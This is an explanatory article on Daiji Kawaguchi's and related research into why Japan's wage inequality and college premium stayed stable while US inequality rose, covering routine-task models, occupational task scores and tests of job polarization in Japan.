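# Daiji Kawaguchi on computers, job tasks and polarization in Japan

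## Skills, tasks and the meaning of polarization

Daiji Kawaguchi is a Japanese labor economist and a professor at the University of Tokyo. According to the university's page *KAWAGUCHI, Daiji*, he received a doctorate from Michigan State University in 2002 and spent many years at Hitotsubashi University before moving to the University of Tokyo in 2016. With the economist Yuko Mori, he has studied why wage inequality changed so differently in Japan and the United States, even though both countries went through the same spread of computers and the same globalization. Kawaguchi and Mori point out in *Winning the Race against Technology* that wage inequality has grown in the United States since the early 1980s, while Japan has had no comparable increase. In *Why has wage inequality evolved so differently between Japan and the US?* (2016), they estimate that between 1986 and 2008 the college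 premium, the wage gap between college and high-school graduates, fell from about 42% to 40% in Japan and rose from about 54% to 92% in the United States.

This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of American inequality, skill-biased technological change (SBTC), which holds that new technology raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. An early paper by Kawaguchi and Mori, *Stable Wage Distribution in Japan, 1982-2002* (2008), was subtitled "A Counter Example of SBTC?" While they were comparing graduates with non-graduates, other economists had begun to study the tasks workers do, whatever their schooling. The claim that computers "polarize" a labor market comes from this research on tasks and relies on different terms.

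### From skills to tasks

A task is a unit of work activity, such as checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A skill is a worker's capacity to perform tasks. An accountant who spends a year answering telephones has roughly the same skills as before but performs very different tasks.

For most of the twentieth century, economists analyzed labor markets in terms of skill. Ryo Kambayashi (神林, 2018), a Japanese labor economist, traces this history in *技術と職業構造と労働市場* ("Technology, Occupational Structure and the Labor Market"). Between the world wars, "skilled labor" in the United States still meant craft experience, and the worry was that skilled weavers who lost their jobs could not find work in the new heavy industries. Schooling later replaced experience as the usual measure of skill, and it became standard after Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy showed in 1992 that widening wage gaps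 between education groups lay behind the rise in American wage inequality. By the early 2000s, economists had settled on a model in which computers complement high-skilled workers and substitute for low-skilled ones, and the model broadly fit the data.

The model did not explain why a degree, in itself, should make someone better suited to an office full of computers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) reported the complaint that talk of skill bias "merely labels the correlation without explaining its cause." They proposed to ask what computers do, and which human activities they replace or make more valuable.

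Researchers in several countries, including Britain, also found that when workers were divided into three groups by education, demand grew for the top and bottom groups and fell only for the middle one. Skill bias could not produce this pattern. If computers favor education, demand should grow fastest for the top group, more slowly for the middle one and slowest for the bottom. As Kambayashi (神林, 2026) observes in *ミスマッチ研究における「スキルからタスクへ」の転回* ("The Turn from Skills to Tasks in Mismatch Research"), if the theory is revised to give skill several dimensions, "high" and "low" skill stop having a clear meaning, and years of schooling no longer work as a stand-in for skill.

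### The routine-task account

Autor and colleagues call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled check are routine for most adults, but both counted as non-routine in 2003 because nobody could write down the rules for them. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line was routine, and so was much of a bookkeeper's calculating. The definition therefore depends on the technology of the day. Machine learning changes which tasks count as routine because it infers rules from examples instead of needing a programmer to spell them out.

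Their formal model is small. Output $Q$ depends on routine labor $L_R$, non-routine labor $L_N$ and computer capital $C$:

$$Q=(L_R+C)^{1-\beta}L_N^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

Computers and routine workers enter production as a sum, so one can replace the other unit for unit, and $\beta$ measures how much non-routine work matters in production. Since firms can buy routine work from either source, the wage for routine work equals the price of computing and falls with it. Non-routine work becomes more productive as firms combine it with more of the cheaper routine input. For example, a lawyer does better legal research with a better database. In the model, each 1% fall in the price of computing raises non-routine pay relative to routine pay by $1/\beta$ percent, which is 2% if $\beta$ is one half. Workers who were nearly indifferent between the two kinds of work then switch to non-routine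 work. The economy uses more routine input than before, with computers supplying all of the increase and people supplying less.

One prediction is that industries that relied heavily on routine tasks before computers existed should later have bought the most computers. Autor and colleagues ranked 140 American industries by their computer use in 1997 and compared the ranking with each industry's routine share in 1960. An industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher ranked, on average, 19 percentile points higher in computer adoption. The relationship is clear, but routine share accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The timing also fits, since the move away from routine work within industries had little connection with computerization in the 1960s and a stronger one in later decades.

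The 2003 model does not by itself explain why middle-wage jobs decline. It leaves out physical work that needs flexibility, such as cleaning or driving, because Autor and colleagues expected computers neither to replace it much nor to help it much. Their main result was that task shifts could account for about 60% of the estimated rise in relative demand for college labor between 1970 and 1998. Polarization also depends on how different tasks are paid, which Komatsu and Mugiyama (2022) describe directly in *Trends in Task Distribution in Japan, 1990–2015*. Jobs heavy in routine tasks tend to pay middling wages, while non-routine jobs pay well if they involve analysis or dealing with people at a high level, and poorly if they are manual. A decline in routine work therefore reduces the share of jobs in the middle of the wage distribution.

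### Five types of task

Researchers usually sort tasks by whether they are routine and whether they are mental or physical, then split non-routine mental work in two. The table below combines the effects Autor and colleagues expect with occupations that score high in Komatsu and Mugiyama's Japanese data.

| Task type | What it involves | Japanese occupation | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
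| Non-routine analytical | Solving problems by abstract thinking | Natural science researchers | Strong complement: the work becomes more valuable |
| Non-routine interactive | Negotiating, managing, advising | Corporate managers | Strong complement |
| Routine cognitive | Clerical and information work under explicit rules | Accountancy clerks | Substantial substitution |
| Routine manual | Physical work under explicit rules | Metal cutting and machining workers | Substantial substitution |
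| Non-routine manual | Physical work that has to adapt to the situation | Home visiting care workers | Limited effect either way |

Real occupations mix these five types of task. Japanese nurses, for example, score above average on all of them. A computer can also take over only the rule-bound part of a job, and the job may then survive with different tasks. Autor and colleagues give the example of the cash machine, which took over much of a bank teller's work but could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

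The labels fit some occupations better than others. Railway drivers have the highest score in Japan on both routine measures, which is reasonable for such procedural work, though few people would call them typical factory or office workers. Midwives score highest on the non-routine manual measure, so a high score there does not necessarily mean low pay. Building cleaners score below average on the same measure, even though the 2003 paper uses janitorial work as a standard example of non-routine manual work. Komatsu and Mugiyama built their index partly from caring for others and working with the public, and cleaners do little of either.

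### What can polarize

"Polarization" has several meanings in this literature, and a country can have one kind without another.

Job polarization is growth in the employment shares of high-paid and low-paid occupations while the middle-paid share shrinks. For example, an economy of 100 workers might start with 30 in high-paid jobs, 50 in middle-paid jobs and 20 in low-paid jobs, and some years later have 36, 38 and 26. The middle has lost 12 workers, and each end has gained 6. If the numbers had instead gone to 44, 36 and 20, the middle would have shrunk by even more, but all of its loss would have gone to the top. This is general upgrading. Distinguishing polarization from upgrading therefore requires checking whether the low-paid share has grown, as well as whether the middle has shrunk.

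Now suppose the numbers stay at 30, 50 and 20, and the 50 middle-paid workers are all clerks. They spend 70% of their time on routine work at first, and 50% once software handles the filing. Routine clerical work falls from the equivalent of 35 full-time workers to 25. Nobody has changed occupation, so there is no job polarization, but the task content of the economy is quite different.

Task polarization means that non-routine tasks grow at both the high-skill and the low-skill end while routine tasks shrink. The clerks' case does not qualify if they spend all their freed hours advising customers, because then only the high-skill end has grown. Task polarization can also occur without job polarization, because it is defined by tasks and not wages. Hiring more midwives, for example, adds non-routine manual tasks but may not add any low-paid jobs, since midwives are trained professionals.

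Wage polarization means that wages rise faster at the top and the bottom than in the middle. It may or may not accompany job polarization. If displaced clerks crowd into the 26 low-paid jobs, they may push wages down there, so that employment polarizes while low pay falls further behind. The college premium is a separate measure, the wage gap between two groups of people, and its stability in Japan does not show what happened to the mix of Japanese jobs.

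Any comparison of whether Japan polarized "as the United States did" has to specify a period, because the United States has moved from polarization to upgrading. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, find that employment has recently declined in both low- and middle-paid occupations and grown rapidly in high-paid ones. According to a passage from their paper in Conversable Economist's *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024), polarization was strong from 2000 to 2010 and much weaker until 2016, and there has been none since.

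### How an occupation gets a task score

Researchers measure the tasks of a whole workforce indirectly. They turn descriptions from an occupational database into scores, then combine the scores with census counts of how many people work in each occupation.

The oldest such database is the US Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the Department of Labor first published in the late 1930s to help place job seekers. Its examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 dimensions. Autor and colleagues chose one rating for each task type. They used mathematical reasoning to measure analytical work (an economist gets 5 out of 6) and finger dexterity, a rough proxy, to measure routine manual work. The successor database, O*NET, relies mainly on questionnaires and job advertisements, which makes it cheaper and quicker to update. Japan had a comparable site called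 Career Matrix, covering about 500 occupations, until the government closed it after a spending review. In 2020 the labor ministry released a new one, the Japanese O-NET, whose numerical scores come mostly from online surveys of workers.

Komatsu and Mugiyama's procedure for the Japanese O-NET is typical. They measure routine cognitive work with three items: how important it is to repeat the same tasks, how important it is to be exact, and how far the work comes with its priorities and goals already fixed. They rescale each item so that the average Japanese worker in 2005 scores zero and one standard deviation equals one, then add the items and rescale the total in the same way. Accountancy clerks score about 1.8, well above average. The choice of items affects the trend. An earlier Japanese series based on a single item about operating equipment for this category showed a different one.

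The last step is to average over the workforce. If $s_o$ is the share of workers in occupation $o$ and $\tau_o$ is the occupation's score for some task, the economy's score is $T=\sum_o s_o\tau_o$. Between a first year 0 and a later year 1 it changes by

$$\Delta T=\sum_o \Delta s_o\,\tau_{o,0}+\sum_o s_{o,1}\,\Delta\tau_o .$$

The first sum measures the movement of workers between occupations, and the second measures changes in the work within each occupation. Komatsu and Mugiyama have only one round of scores, from surveys between 2018 and 2021, and they apply it to every census from 1990 to 2015. A clerk in 1990 therefore gets the score of a clerk thirty years later, which makes the second sum zero by construction, as they acknowledge. In the invented economy, a researcher who surveyed the clerks only at the end would record 25 workers' worth of routine work in both years and conclude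 that nothing had changed.

In the American case, task changes within occupations made up almost half of the effect that Autor and colleagues found on demand for graduates. They could measure these changes because the Dictionary had editions in 1977 and 1991, which let them compare the same occupation at two dates. There is no equivalent figure for Japan, but there are reasons to think that missing these changes is at least as serious a problem there. Japanese firms rotate employees through different duties, and people asked for their occupation often answer "company employee." When the international classification of occupations began to separate jobs by skill level in 1988, Japan's statistics bureau objected that an assistant nurse is a nurse at an early stage of her career, and kept the two together in official statistics. Kambayashi concluded more generally in a 2018 article that other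 countries tend to define a new occupation when the tasks change, while people in Japan expect the tasks to change within the same occupation.

The scores may also partly measure skills rather than tasks. Many Japanese firms have traditionally graded and paid employees by their ability to do work rather than by the job they hold, and Kambayashi found that the 35 "tasks" in Career Matrix were hard to tell apart from skills. Workers filling in a questionnaire may also blur the two. An occupational average cannot show where a particular person's skills and tasks differ, as with the accountant answering telephones.

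## Computers, college graduates and Japan's stable wages

Kawaguchi and Mori grouped workers by schooling, which household surveys record directly, rather than by task. They considered Japan a good place to study how computers affect wages because pay there responds fairly freely to supply and demand. Japanese employers and unions mostly bargain company by company. In much of continental Europe, they negotiate wages centrally, so a fall in demand for less educated workers may reduce their employment instead of their pay.

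### How stable wages were

Earlier research on Japanese wages relied mainly on a government survey of company payrolls. This survey does not record the schooling of part-time workers, so researchers usually left them out, and critics suspected that inequality was growing among the people missing from the data. By 2007, about a third of the labor force was part-time, temporary or otherwise outside regular employment. For their 2008 paper, Kawaguchi and Mori used the Employment Status Survey, which covers about 440,000 households and about a million people every five years and includes workers on every kind of contract. They studied workers aged 22 to 59 in the five waves from 1982 to 2002.

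The survey records income and hours only in ranges, so hourly wages calculated from it are rough and more useful for measuring changes over time than levels. Real wages rose about 30% over the twenty years at all points in the wage distribution. The gap between well-paid men and the median man widened between 1987 and 1992 and then stopped growing. Among women, wages rose faster for the lowest-paid than for those in the middle.

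This stability could still conceal a change in what employers paid for a given skill, because the workforce had become older and better educated. Kawaguchi and Mori therefore reweighted the 2002 workers to have the 1982 mix of education, experience and tenure (years with the current employer). The method, which DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux introduced in 1996, starts by pooling the workers from both years. For each set of characteristics $x$, the researcher estimates the probability $p(x)$ that a worker with those characteristics comes from the 1982 survey. If $P$ is the share of 1982 workers in the pool, each 2002 worker gets the weight

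$$\omega(x)=\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

Suppose university graduates with ten years' experience made up 5% of workers in 1982 and 10% in 2002. Each such graduate in the 2002 data then counts as half a worker but keeps their 2002 wage. The reweighted data show what wages would have been in 2002 if pay for each type of worker had changed as it did but the mix of workers had stayed the same.

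For men, this hypothetical distribution was almost identical to the real one in 1982, so Kawaguchi and Mori concluded that the price of skill had barely changed. The result is more convincing for the spread of wages than for their level. In the paper's regressions, changes in workers' characteristics explain only about 38% of the rise in men's average wage, and the rest came from higher pay for workers with the same characteristics. The regressions do support the claim about skill prices, since an extra year of schooling raised a man's hourly wage by about 9.6% in 1982 and 8.9% in 2002.

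### A race between supply and demand

If computers were raising demand for graduates, something must have stopped their relative pay from rising. Kawaguchi and Mori's answer is that the number of graduates grew just as fast as demand. They use a model from David Card and Thomas Lemieux (2001), in which firms produce output $Q$ with graduate labor $L_c$ and high-school labor $L_h$:

$$Q=\left[(\theta_cL_c)^{\eta}+(\theta_hL_h)^{\eta}\right]^{1/\eta},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\eta}.$$

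Here $\theta_c$ and $\theta_h$ are the efficiency of each group, and $\sigma$ measures how easily firms can substitute one group for the other. When graduates' relative wage falls by 1%, firms raise the ratio of graduates to high-school workers by $\sigma$ percent. If firms pay each group what its last hour of work adds to output, the college premium is

$$\ln\frac{w_c}{w_h}=\left(1-\frac1\sigma\right)\ln\frac{\theta_c}{\theta_h}-\frac1\sigma\ln\frac{L_c}{L_h}.$$

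This measures the premium in log points, where 0.35 is about 42%. Nobody can observe the efficiency terms, so Kawaguchi and Mori replace them with a steady yearly trend $\gamma$. Over a period of $\Delta t$ years, the premium then changes by

$$\Delta\ln\frac{w_c}{w_h}=\gamma\,\Delta t-\frac1\sigma\,\Delta\ln\frac{L_c}{L_h}.$$

The trend $\gamma$ is how fast the premium would grow if the relative supply of graduates did not change. The full model also lets workers of different ages be imperfect substitutes, so a surge of graduates in their forties mainly lowers the premium for that age group.

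The 2008 paper has two sets of estimates. The ordinary least squares estimates treat the hours that graduates work as given. The instrumental-variables estimates use the number of graduates in the population instead, because higher pay may lead graduates to work more. The last column below is $\sigma$ times $\gamma$, the supply growth that would keep the premium flat.

| Method | $\sigma$ | Demand trend per year | Supply growth for a flat premium |
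|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.50 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Instrumental variables | 0.78 | 6.3% | 4.9% |

With $\sigma=1.5$, each 1% increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers the premium by about 0.67%. Supply growth of 5.4% a year therefore exactly offsets the 3.6 points a year that demand adds to the premium. If supply grew by only 3% a year, it would offset 2 of those points, and the premium would rise by 1.6 points a year.

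Both sets of estimates are too imprecise to rule out that supply had no effect or that there was no demand trend. The relative supply of graduates rose in nearly a straight line, and the model assumes that technology does too, so the data can show that the two forces roughly canceled out but not how strong either one was. This is also why the last column is so similar in the two rows even though the estimates behind it differ. The lower value of $\sigma$ is below one, which implies that technology that makes graduates more efficient reduces their relative pay. The positive trend would then mean that high-school workers' efficiency had grown faster, which is not what people usually mean when they say that computers favor graduates.

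Differences between age groups are better evidence that supply matters. Kawaguchi and Mori found that between 1986 and 2008, the supply of college graduates relative to high-school graduates more than tripled among men aged 50 to 59, and their college wage premium fell from about 0.7 to 0.4 log points. Among men aged 25 to 29, relative supply grew much less and the premium rose from 0.08 to about 0.18. A technology trend that affects every age group equally cannot produce this pattern. The estimates of substitution between age groups are fairly precise, but they would be misleading if new technology had especially favored young graduates.

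### Computers and graduates by industry

Kawaguchi and Mori acknowledged in 2008 that the wage estimates were only weak evidence of rising demand for graduates, and looked for more direct evidence. If computers raise demand for graduates, the industries that computerize fastest should increase their share of graduates fastest. Kawaguchi and Mori measured computerization in two ways. For 36 industries, they divided investment in IT equipment by total hours worked. For 17 broader industries, they used the share of workers who said in a social survey in the early 2000s that they used a computer at work, and assumed that nobody had done so in 1982. They compared each measure with the change between 1982 and 2002 in the ratio of university to high-school graduates, which they calculated from wages, hours and numbers of workers.

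A simple comparison shows no reliable link. The estimates for IT investment are positive but not much larger than their standard errors, and those for computer use are indistinguishable from zero. A link appears only after Kawaguchi and Mori control for each industry's ratio of graduates in 1982. The IT investment estimates then roughly double, and all three are just over twice their standard errors. For computer use, only the estimate based on wages reaches that level.

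This control is reasonable because industries that already employed many graduates tended to add them more slowly and may also have bought more computers, which would hide a real link in the simple comparison. But the causal claim now depends on this adjustment being right, with only 36 or 17 data points to check it. The control also does not establish whether the graduates or the computers came first. An industry might have hired graduates because its products were becoming more complex, then bought computers for them to use. Doms, Dunne and Troske faced this problem in 1997 with data on individual American plants. Computer investment and skilled labor were correlated, but comparisons within the same plant over time cast doubt on whether the computers were the cause.

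The industry test also differs from the one Autor and colleagues ran in the United States, which used an industry's routine tasks to predict how many computers it would buy. Kawaguchi and Mori's test doesn't measure tasks, so it would give the same result whether computers had replaced high-school graduates' filing or made engineers more productive.

### The comparison with the United States

Kawaguchi and Mori later reworked the 2008 paper into a comparison of Japan and the United States, released as a working paper in 2014 and published in 2016. For Japan they switched to the Labor Force Survey, which also covers non-regular workers. Between 1986 and 2008, the college premium fell from 0.35 to 0.34 log points in Japan and rose from 0.43 to 0.65 in the United States. The relative supply of graduates grew about twice as fast in Japan. Katz and Revenga had already used slower growth in the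 number of American graduates to help explain why the premium rose so much more in the United States than in Japan during the 1980s.

Much of the difference in the supply of graduates came from birth rates. Universities add places slowly, so people born in years with few births have a better chance of getting in. In Japan, births fell from 2.7 million to 1.6 million a year soon after the war, while the education ministry expanded the universities. About 10% of Japanese born in 1947 went to a four-year college, compared with 28% of those born in 1956. Attendance then stalled at around 25% for people born up to 1971, because births had recovered and the ministry was limiting places. It reached 40% for those born in 1983, after the ministry relaxed its rules in 1991. In the United States, the baby boom lasted until 1964, and the large number of people competing for college places kept some of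 them out. Japanese universities were also cheaper to expand, spending about $16,000 per student in 2009 compared with $29,000 in the United States. Since births and government policy largely determined the number of graduates, Kawaguchi and Mori could treat it as independent of current wages.

They then estimated how much the American college premium would have risen if the supply of college graduates had grown as it did in Japan. American supply had not grown at a steady rate, so they could separate its effect from a steady demand trend, which they estimated at 1.3 points a year. With Japan's supply growth, the American premium would have risen by 0.15 log points instead of 0.23. That difference of 0.08 is a third of the 0.24 gap that opened between the two countries.

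This result depends heavily on $\sigma$. The supply coefficient in their American estimates implies a value of nearly 7 (the text of the 2014 paper gives about 5). Card and Lemieux had found about 2, and Autor, Katz and Kearney about 1.5. With a lower value, the same difference in supply would explain more of the contrast. Kawaguchi and Mori also caution that the division between supply and technology changes with the sample and the specification.

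In the new data, the estimated demand trend and supply effect for Japan were both close to zero, whereas the 2008 paper had put the demand trend at 3.6% to 6.3% a year. To repeat the exercise for Japan, Kawaguchi and Mori therefore assumed a demand trend 72% as large as the American one, a "guesstimate" based on ICT equipment's smaller contribution to capital growth in Japan. On that assumption, Japan's premium would have risen by 0.13 log points instead of falling by 0.01 if supply had grown at the American rate. Supply would then explain 0.14 of the 0.24, or 58%.

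In 2014 Kawaguchi and Mori preferred the estimate of one third because it did not rely on an assumed trend. In the published article they instead put the share at about 60%, close to their earlier simulation for Japan. That simulation's result depends on the demand trend it assumes. Because Japan's premium was flat, the estimated supply effect has to roughly cancel that trend. A larger assumed trend therefore makes supply look more important, and with a trend of zero the estimated supply effect would be close to zero.

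Supply therefore leaves between two fifths and two thirds of the contrast unexplained. In their summary of the 2014 paper, Kawaguchi and Mori attribute all of the remainder to slower growth in demand for graduates in Japan. The paper itself is more cautious and leaves room for unidentified factors. The remainder could include anything besides supply that held down graduates' pay in Japan or raised it in the United States. Employers' characteristics may be among these factors. Ikeuchi, Fukao and Perugini (2021), in *Establishment Size, Workforce Composition and the College Wage Gap in Japan*, found that wage gaps by education within Japanese firms tend to be wider where workplaces are larger and more of the staff are regular employees. The supply-and-demand model does not include workplace size or the share of regular employees.

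A flat college premium also cannot show whether Japanese jobs polarized, because it compares groups of people rather than the work they do. It mainly reflects the upper half of the wage distribution. In Kawaguchi and Mori's data for the two countries, a higher premium was associated with a wider gap between top and middle wages but a slightly narrower gap between middle and bottom wages.

### Seniority pay as a rival explanation

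Kawaguchi has also worked on another explanation for Japan's stable inequality, based on pay for long service. Japanese firms have traditionally raised wages steadily with tenure, partly to reward skills useful mainly within the firm. In *Changing Unchanged Inequality*, Yamada and Kawaguchi (2012) studied payroll records from 1991 to 2008, covering at least 577,000 full-time men each year. They split the variance of log wages into differences between groups defined by education, experience and tenure, and differences among workers within each group.

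Men's wage inequality fell in the 1990s because the gaps between groups narrowed. A lower return to tenure accounted for about two thirds of this narrowing, and a lower return to education for only about a tenth. For a man with 20 years' service, one more year raised pay by about 2.7% in 1991 and 2.1% in 2008. Bonuses, which rise with tenure, also shrank from 28.6% of regular wages to 21.6%. After 2000, the return to university education rose slightly, which would have widened the gaps between groups, but the falling return to tenure more than offset it. Overall inequality still rose because wages spread out among similar workers. Part of this came from the growing share of educated and experienced men, whose wages vary more.

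In the published version, *The changing and unchanged nature of inequality and seniority in Japan*, Yamada and Kawaguchi (2015) call the lower return to firm-specific skills a key factor in preventing a rise in inequality during Japan's long stagnation. In *Wage distribution in Japan, 1989–2003*, Kambayashi, Kawaguchi and Yokoyama (2008) found that lower returns to education and tenure had narrowed wage gaps between groups for both sexes. But in the household survey that Kawaguchi and Mori used in 2008, the estimated return to tenure for men was almost the same in 2002 as in 1982. That survey includes self-employed and non-regular workers, for whom seniority pay matters less, and its wage data are rougher.

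Both explanations can be right, because the growth in graduates concerns the college premium and seniority pay concerns the overall spread of wages. Yamada and Kawaguchi themselves interpret the steady return to education, even as the number of graduates grew, as a sign of rising demand for them. But if weaker seniority pay was holding inequality down, a stable wage distribution is not good evidence that the supply of graduates had offset the effect of computers. The two accounts also differ on technology. Kawaguchi and Mori assume that it kept raising demand for graduates, while Yamada and Kawaguchi suggest that slow technological change gave firms less reason to invest in training, which reduced the return to tenure. Yamada and Kawaguchi also point to later retirement, which gives firms a reason to flatten pay over a career.

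Yamada and Kawaguchi also looked briefly at occupations, prompted by the American research on tasks. They found no evidence that pay among similar workers had spread out more in highly skilled professions, such as medicine, engineering and programming, than in other occupations.

### What the supply account predicted

Kawaguchi and Mori predicted at the end of the 2008 paper that the price of skill in Japan should start to rise once growth in the supply of skilled workers slowed. In 2014 they predicted, more specifically, that the college premium would rise among workers over 50, because the share of graduates had stopped growing among people born in the 1960s. Later evidence is mixed. *Changes in the Generative Process of Wage Gaps* reports slightly wider education gaps in the 2010s, while Nagai (2022), in *What is Behind Sluggish Wages for University Graduates?*, found that graduates' wages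 were especially sluggish, most of all for those in their 40s. Most people in their 40s at that time belonged to the cohorts in which college attendance had climbed from 25% to 40%, so under the supply model, graduates of that age should have weak pay.

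## How tasks changed, and whether Japan polarized

Kawaguchi came closest to studying tasks directly in research on factory floors. In *Does Information Technology Induce the De-skilling of Contingent Workers?*, Chuma and Kawaguchi (2010) surveyed workshop supervisors in Japan's electrical and electronic industry about the introduction of IT-based manufacturing information systems. Contingent workers, such as part-timers, fixed-term employees and agency workers, are those whose employment a firm can adjust more cheaply than that of its regular staff. Chuma and Kawaguchi found that the systems widened the variety of tasks these workers performed, contrary to the worry that computers would leave them with only the simplest duties. Productivity in the workshops also grew, but installing a system was not enough by itself, because the gains depended on regular workers sharing information with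 contingent workers and with designers or engineers.

The survey captures changes within an occupation, which fixed occupational scores miss. But it covers a single industry, and more varied work is not necessarily more skilled.

In *Why Has the Fraction of Contingent Workers Increased?*, Asano, Ito and Kawaguchi (2011) report that contingent workers' share of Japanese employment doubled from 17% in 1986 to 34% in 2008. Part-timers' hourly pay stayed at around 45% of regular workers' pay, so the demand for part-timers and the supply of them must both have grown.

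Computers could be one reason. If software standardizes the flow of work, a firm can split up a job that used to need an experienced employee and give parts of it to part-timers. Asano and colleagues looked for this effect in yearly data on about 25,000 firms with at least 50 employees. Firms that used computer networks, or traded over them, employed more part-timers. Industry mix, uncertainty about sales and ICT together account for up to about 60% of the rise in part-timers' share between 1998 and 2006. However, that share rose by only 2.7 percentage points from 1997 to 2006, and network use spread from 68% to 95% of firms over roughly the same years, so part of the correlation may be coincidence. For the whole period from 1986, Asano and colleagues judge that ICT had a limited effect. Changes in the makeup of the workforce and the mix of industries explain about 4 of the 16 points.

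### Task scores for the whole economy

Toshie Ikenaga and Ryo Kambayashi's *Task Polarization in the Japanese Labor Market* (2016) provides the longest record of Japanese tasks, from 1960 to 2005. They scored occupations with the Career Matrix database, using one skill rating for each type of task. Non-routine tasks grew and routine tasks shrank, as in Western countries, but the shift was slower and smaller. It began before Japanese firms invested in IT, so computers cannot have started it.

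Komatsu and Mugiyama used scores from the Japanese O-NET to extend the record to 2015. They found that analytical, interactive and non-routine manual tasks all increased between 1990 and 2015 while routine manual tasks fell, a pattern they call task polarization. Routine cognitive tasks rose until about 2000 and have been flat since 2005. In the United States, the share of workers in clerical jobs fell throughout these years, but in Japan it grew considerably until 2000 and did not drop much afterwards.

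The rise in non-routine manual tasks depends on how they are scored. A year earlier, the same two researchers published a Japanese version of the study, 小松 and 麦山 (2021), *日本版 O-NET の数値情報を使用した応用研究の可能性* ("The Potential for Applied Research Using Numerical Data from the Japanese O-NET"). In that version, these tasks fell from 1990 to 2005 and again from 2005 to 2015. Both versions use the same censuses and switch to a new set of occupation codes in the same year, so neither the period nor the classification explains why the results differ.

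The list of items in the score changed. The 2021 version used two items to stay close to the usual American measure: operating vehicles, and handling objects, tools and controls by hand. Komatsu and Mugiyama warned at the time that these items might miss service work. In 2022 they replaced them with four: general physical activity, handling and moving objects, caring for others, and working directly with the public. The table shows the effect on some of the occupations whose shares changed most.

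| Occupation | Change in share of workers, 2005–2015 (points) | Non-routine manual score, 2021 version | Non-routine manual score, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers in medical and welfare facilities | +0.9 | −0.58 | 1.39 |
| Building cleaners | +0.5 | 0.15 | −0.82 |
| Nurses | +0.4 | 0.27 | 2.64 |
| Automobile assembly workers | +0.4 | 1.07 | 0.29 |
| Farm workers | −1.0 | 1.29 | −0.16 |

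Together, the growth in care workers and the decline in farm workers lower the economy's non-routine manual score by about 0.018 standard deviations with the 2021 scores, but raise it by about 0.014 with the 2022 scores.

小松 and 麦山 also applied Ikenaga and Kambayashi's indicators to the new database. For 1990 to 2005 they found the same trends as the older study, with non-routine manual tasks rising and routine cognitive tasks falling. The same censuses can therefore show non-routine manual work growing or shrinking, depending on which questionnaire items a researcher picks.

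The 2022 list fits the idea of flexible physical work better. In the 2021 version, the non-routine manual score had a correlation of 0.74 with the routine manual score, so the two measured much the same thing, and both fell as farming and manufacturing declined. In the 2022 version, the correlation is only 0.35. But the new score is also high for nurses and physiotherapists, so some of its growth comes from trained health professions rather than low-skilled work. Komatsu and Mugiyama had made a similar objection to Ikenaga and Kambayashi's indicator, which gives high scores to judges and dentists.

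The new occupation codes matter more for routine cognitive work. Until 2005, the census put a wide range of office staff into one group, "general clerical workers," with a routine cognitive score of 0.22 in the 2021 version. The new codes split this group up, and its parts average only 0.06, so the older figures probably overstate how routine Japanese office work was. The new codes also show changes within office work. Between 2005 and 2015, general-purpose clerks fell by 0.9 percentage points as a share of all workers, while general affairs and personnel clerks, who do more analytical and interactive work, rose by 0.6.

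In all three sets of indicators, analytical and interactive tasks grew and routine manual tasks declined. Most of the change was among women. Men's scores barely changed overall, and for men aged 25 to 34, analytical and interactive tasks fell between about 1995 and 2005, when firms hired few new graduates. A theory based only on computers would not predict this difference between younger and older men in the same economy.

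National trends like these cannot isolate the effect of ICT. Arai, Fujiwara and Shirota studied that effect by comparing commuting zones, the areas where people both live and work. They found that analytical and interactive tasks rose with ICT while both routine and non-routine manual tasks fell. That looks like upgrading rather than polarization, and it resembles the 2021 series more than the 2022 one. The same question about which occupations should score highly applies to the result for non-routine manual work.

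### Jobs ranked by pay

Sano (2026), in *Examination of the Occupational Polarization Hypothesis*, tested for job polarization without task scores, by tracking the employment shares of occupations grouped by pay. Sano used individual records from the Employment Status Survey for 2007 and 2017, limited to people aged 18 to 69 who worked at least 20 hours a week and were not students. Sano ranked 231 occupations by average hourly earnings in 2007 and divided them into five groups, each with about a fifth of workers.

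| Pay group in 2007 | Typical occupations | Change in share of workers by 2017 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Shop assistants, cooks | −1.08 |
| Second | Care workers, drivers | −0.67 |
| Middle | General-purpose clerks, accountancy clerks | −2.56 |
| Fourth | Nurses, personnel clerks | +2.84 |
| Highest | System designers, elementary school teachers | +1.48 |

The middle group shrank most, as the routine-task account predicts, but the lowest group shrank too, so the overall change was mild upgrading. In the European research that Sano uses for comparison, the top group grew over roughly the same years by about 5 points in Germany, 6 in Sweden and 7.5 in Britain.

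Some low-paid jobs did expand. Building cleaners, for example, rose from 0.64% to 0.98% of workers, but shop assistants, farm workers and textile workers declined by more. Care workers in medical and welfare facilities, who rose from 1.44% to 2.38%, and one group of higher-paid clerks grew the most. Sano links the growth in care work to the long-term care insurance that Japan introduced in 2000, which moved much of the care of elderly people out of the home. In the United States, similar jobs have expanded as cheap private services. In Japan, care workers were in the second pay group and nurses in the fourth.

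Care workers and nurses both score highly on non-routine manual work, so hiring more of them produces task polarization by that measure without adding to the lowest-paid group. This helps to reconcile Sano's result with the 2022 task series. Routine work is not always in the middle of the pay range. Automobile assembly workers were in the highest pay group, and their share rose by half a point.

Average pay by occupation is a rough guide in Japan, because people in the same occupation earn very different amounts depending on their age, contract and firm. Sano checked the ranking against one that adjusts for these differences and found little change. Leaving out people who work fewer than 20 hours could also hide growth at the bottom of the ranking, because their share of working women rose from 10.9% to 14.4%, but Sano reports the same outcome with other cutoffs. The main limitation is that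 the survey's occupational categories were much coarser until 2002, so there is no equally detailed test for the 1980s and 1990s, when computers first spread through Japanese offices.

### What happened to pay

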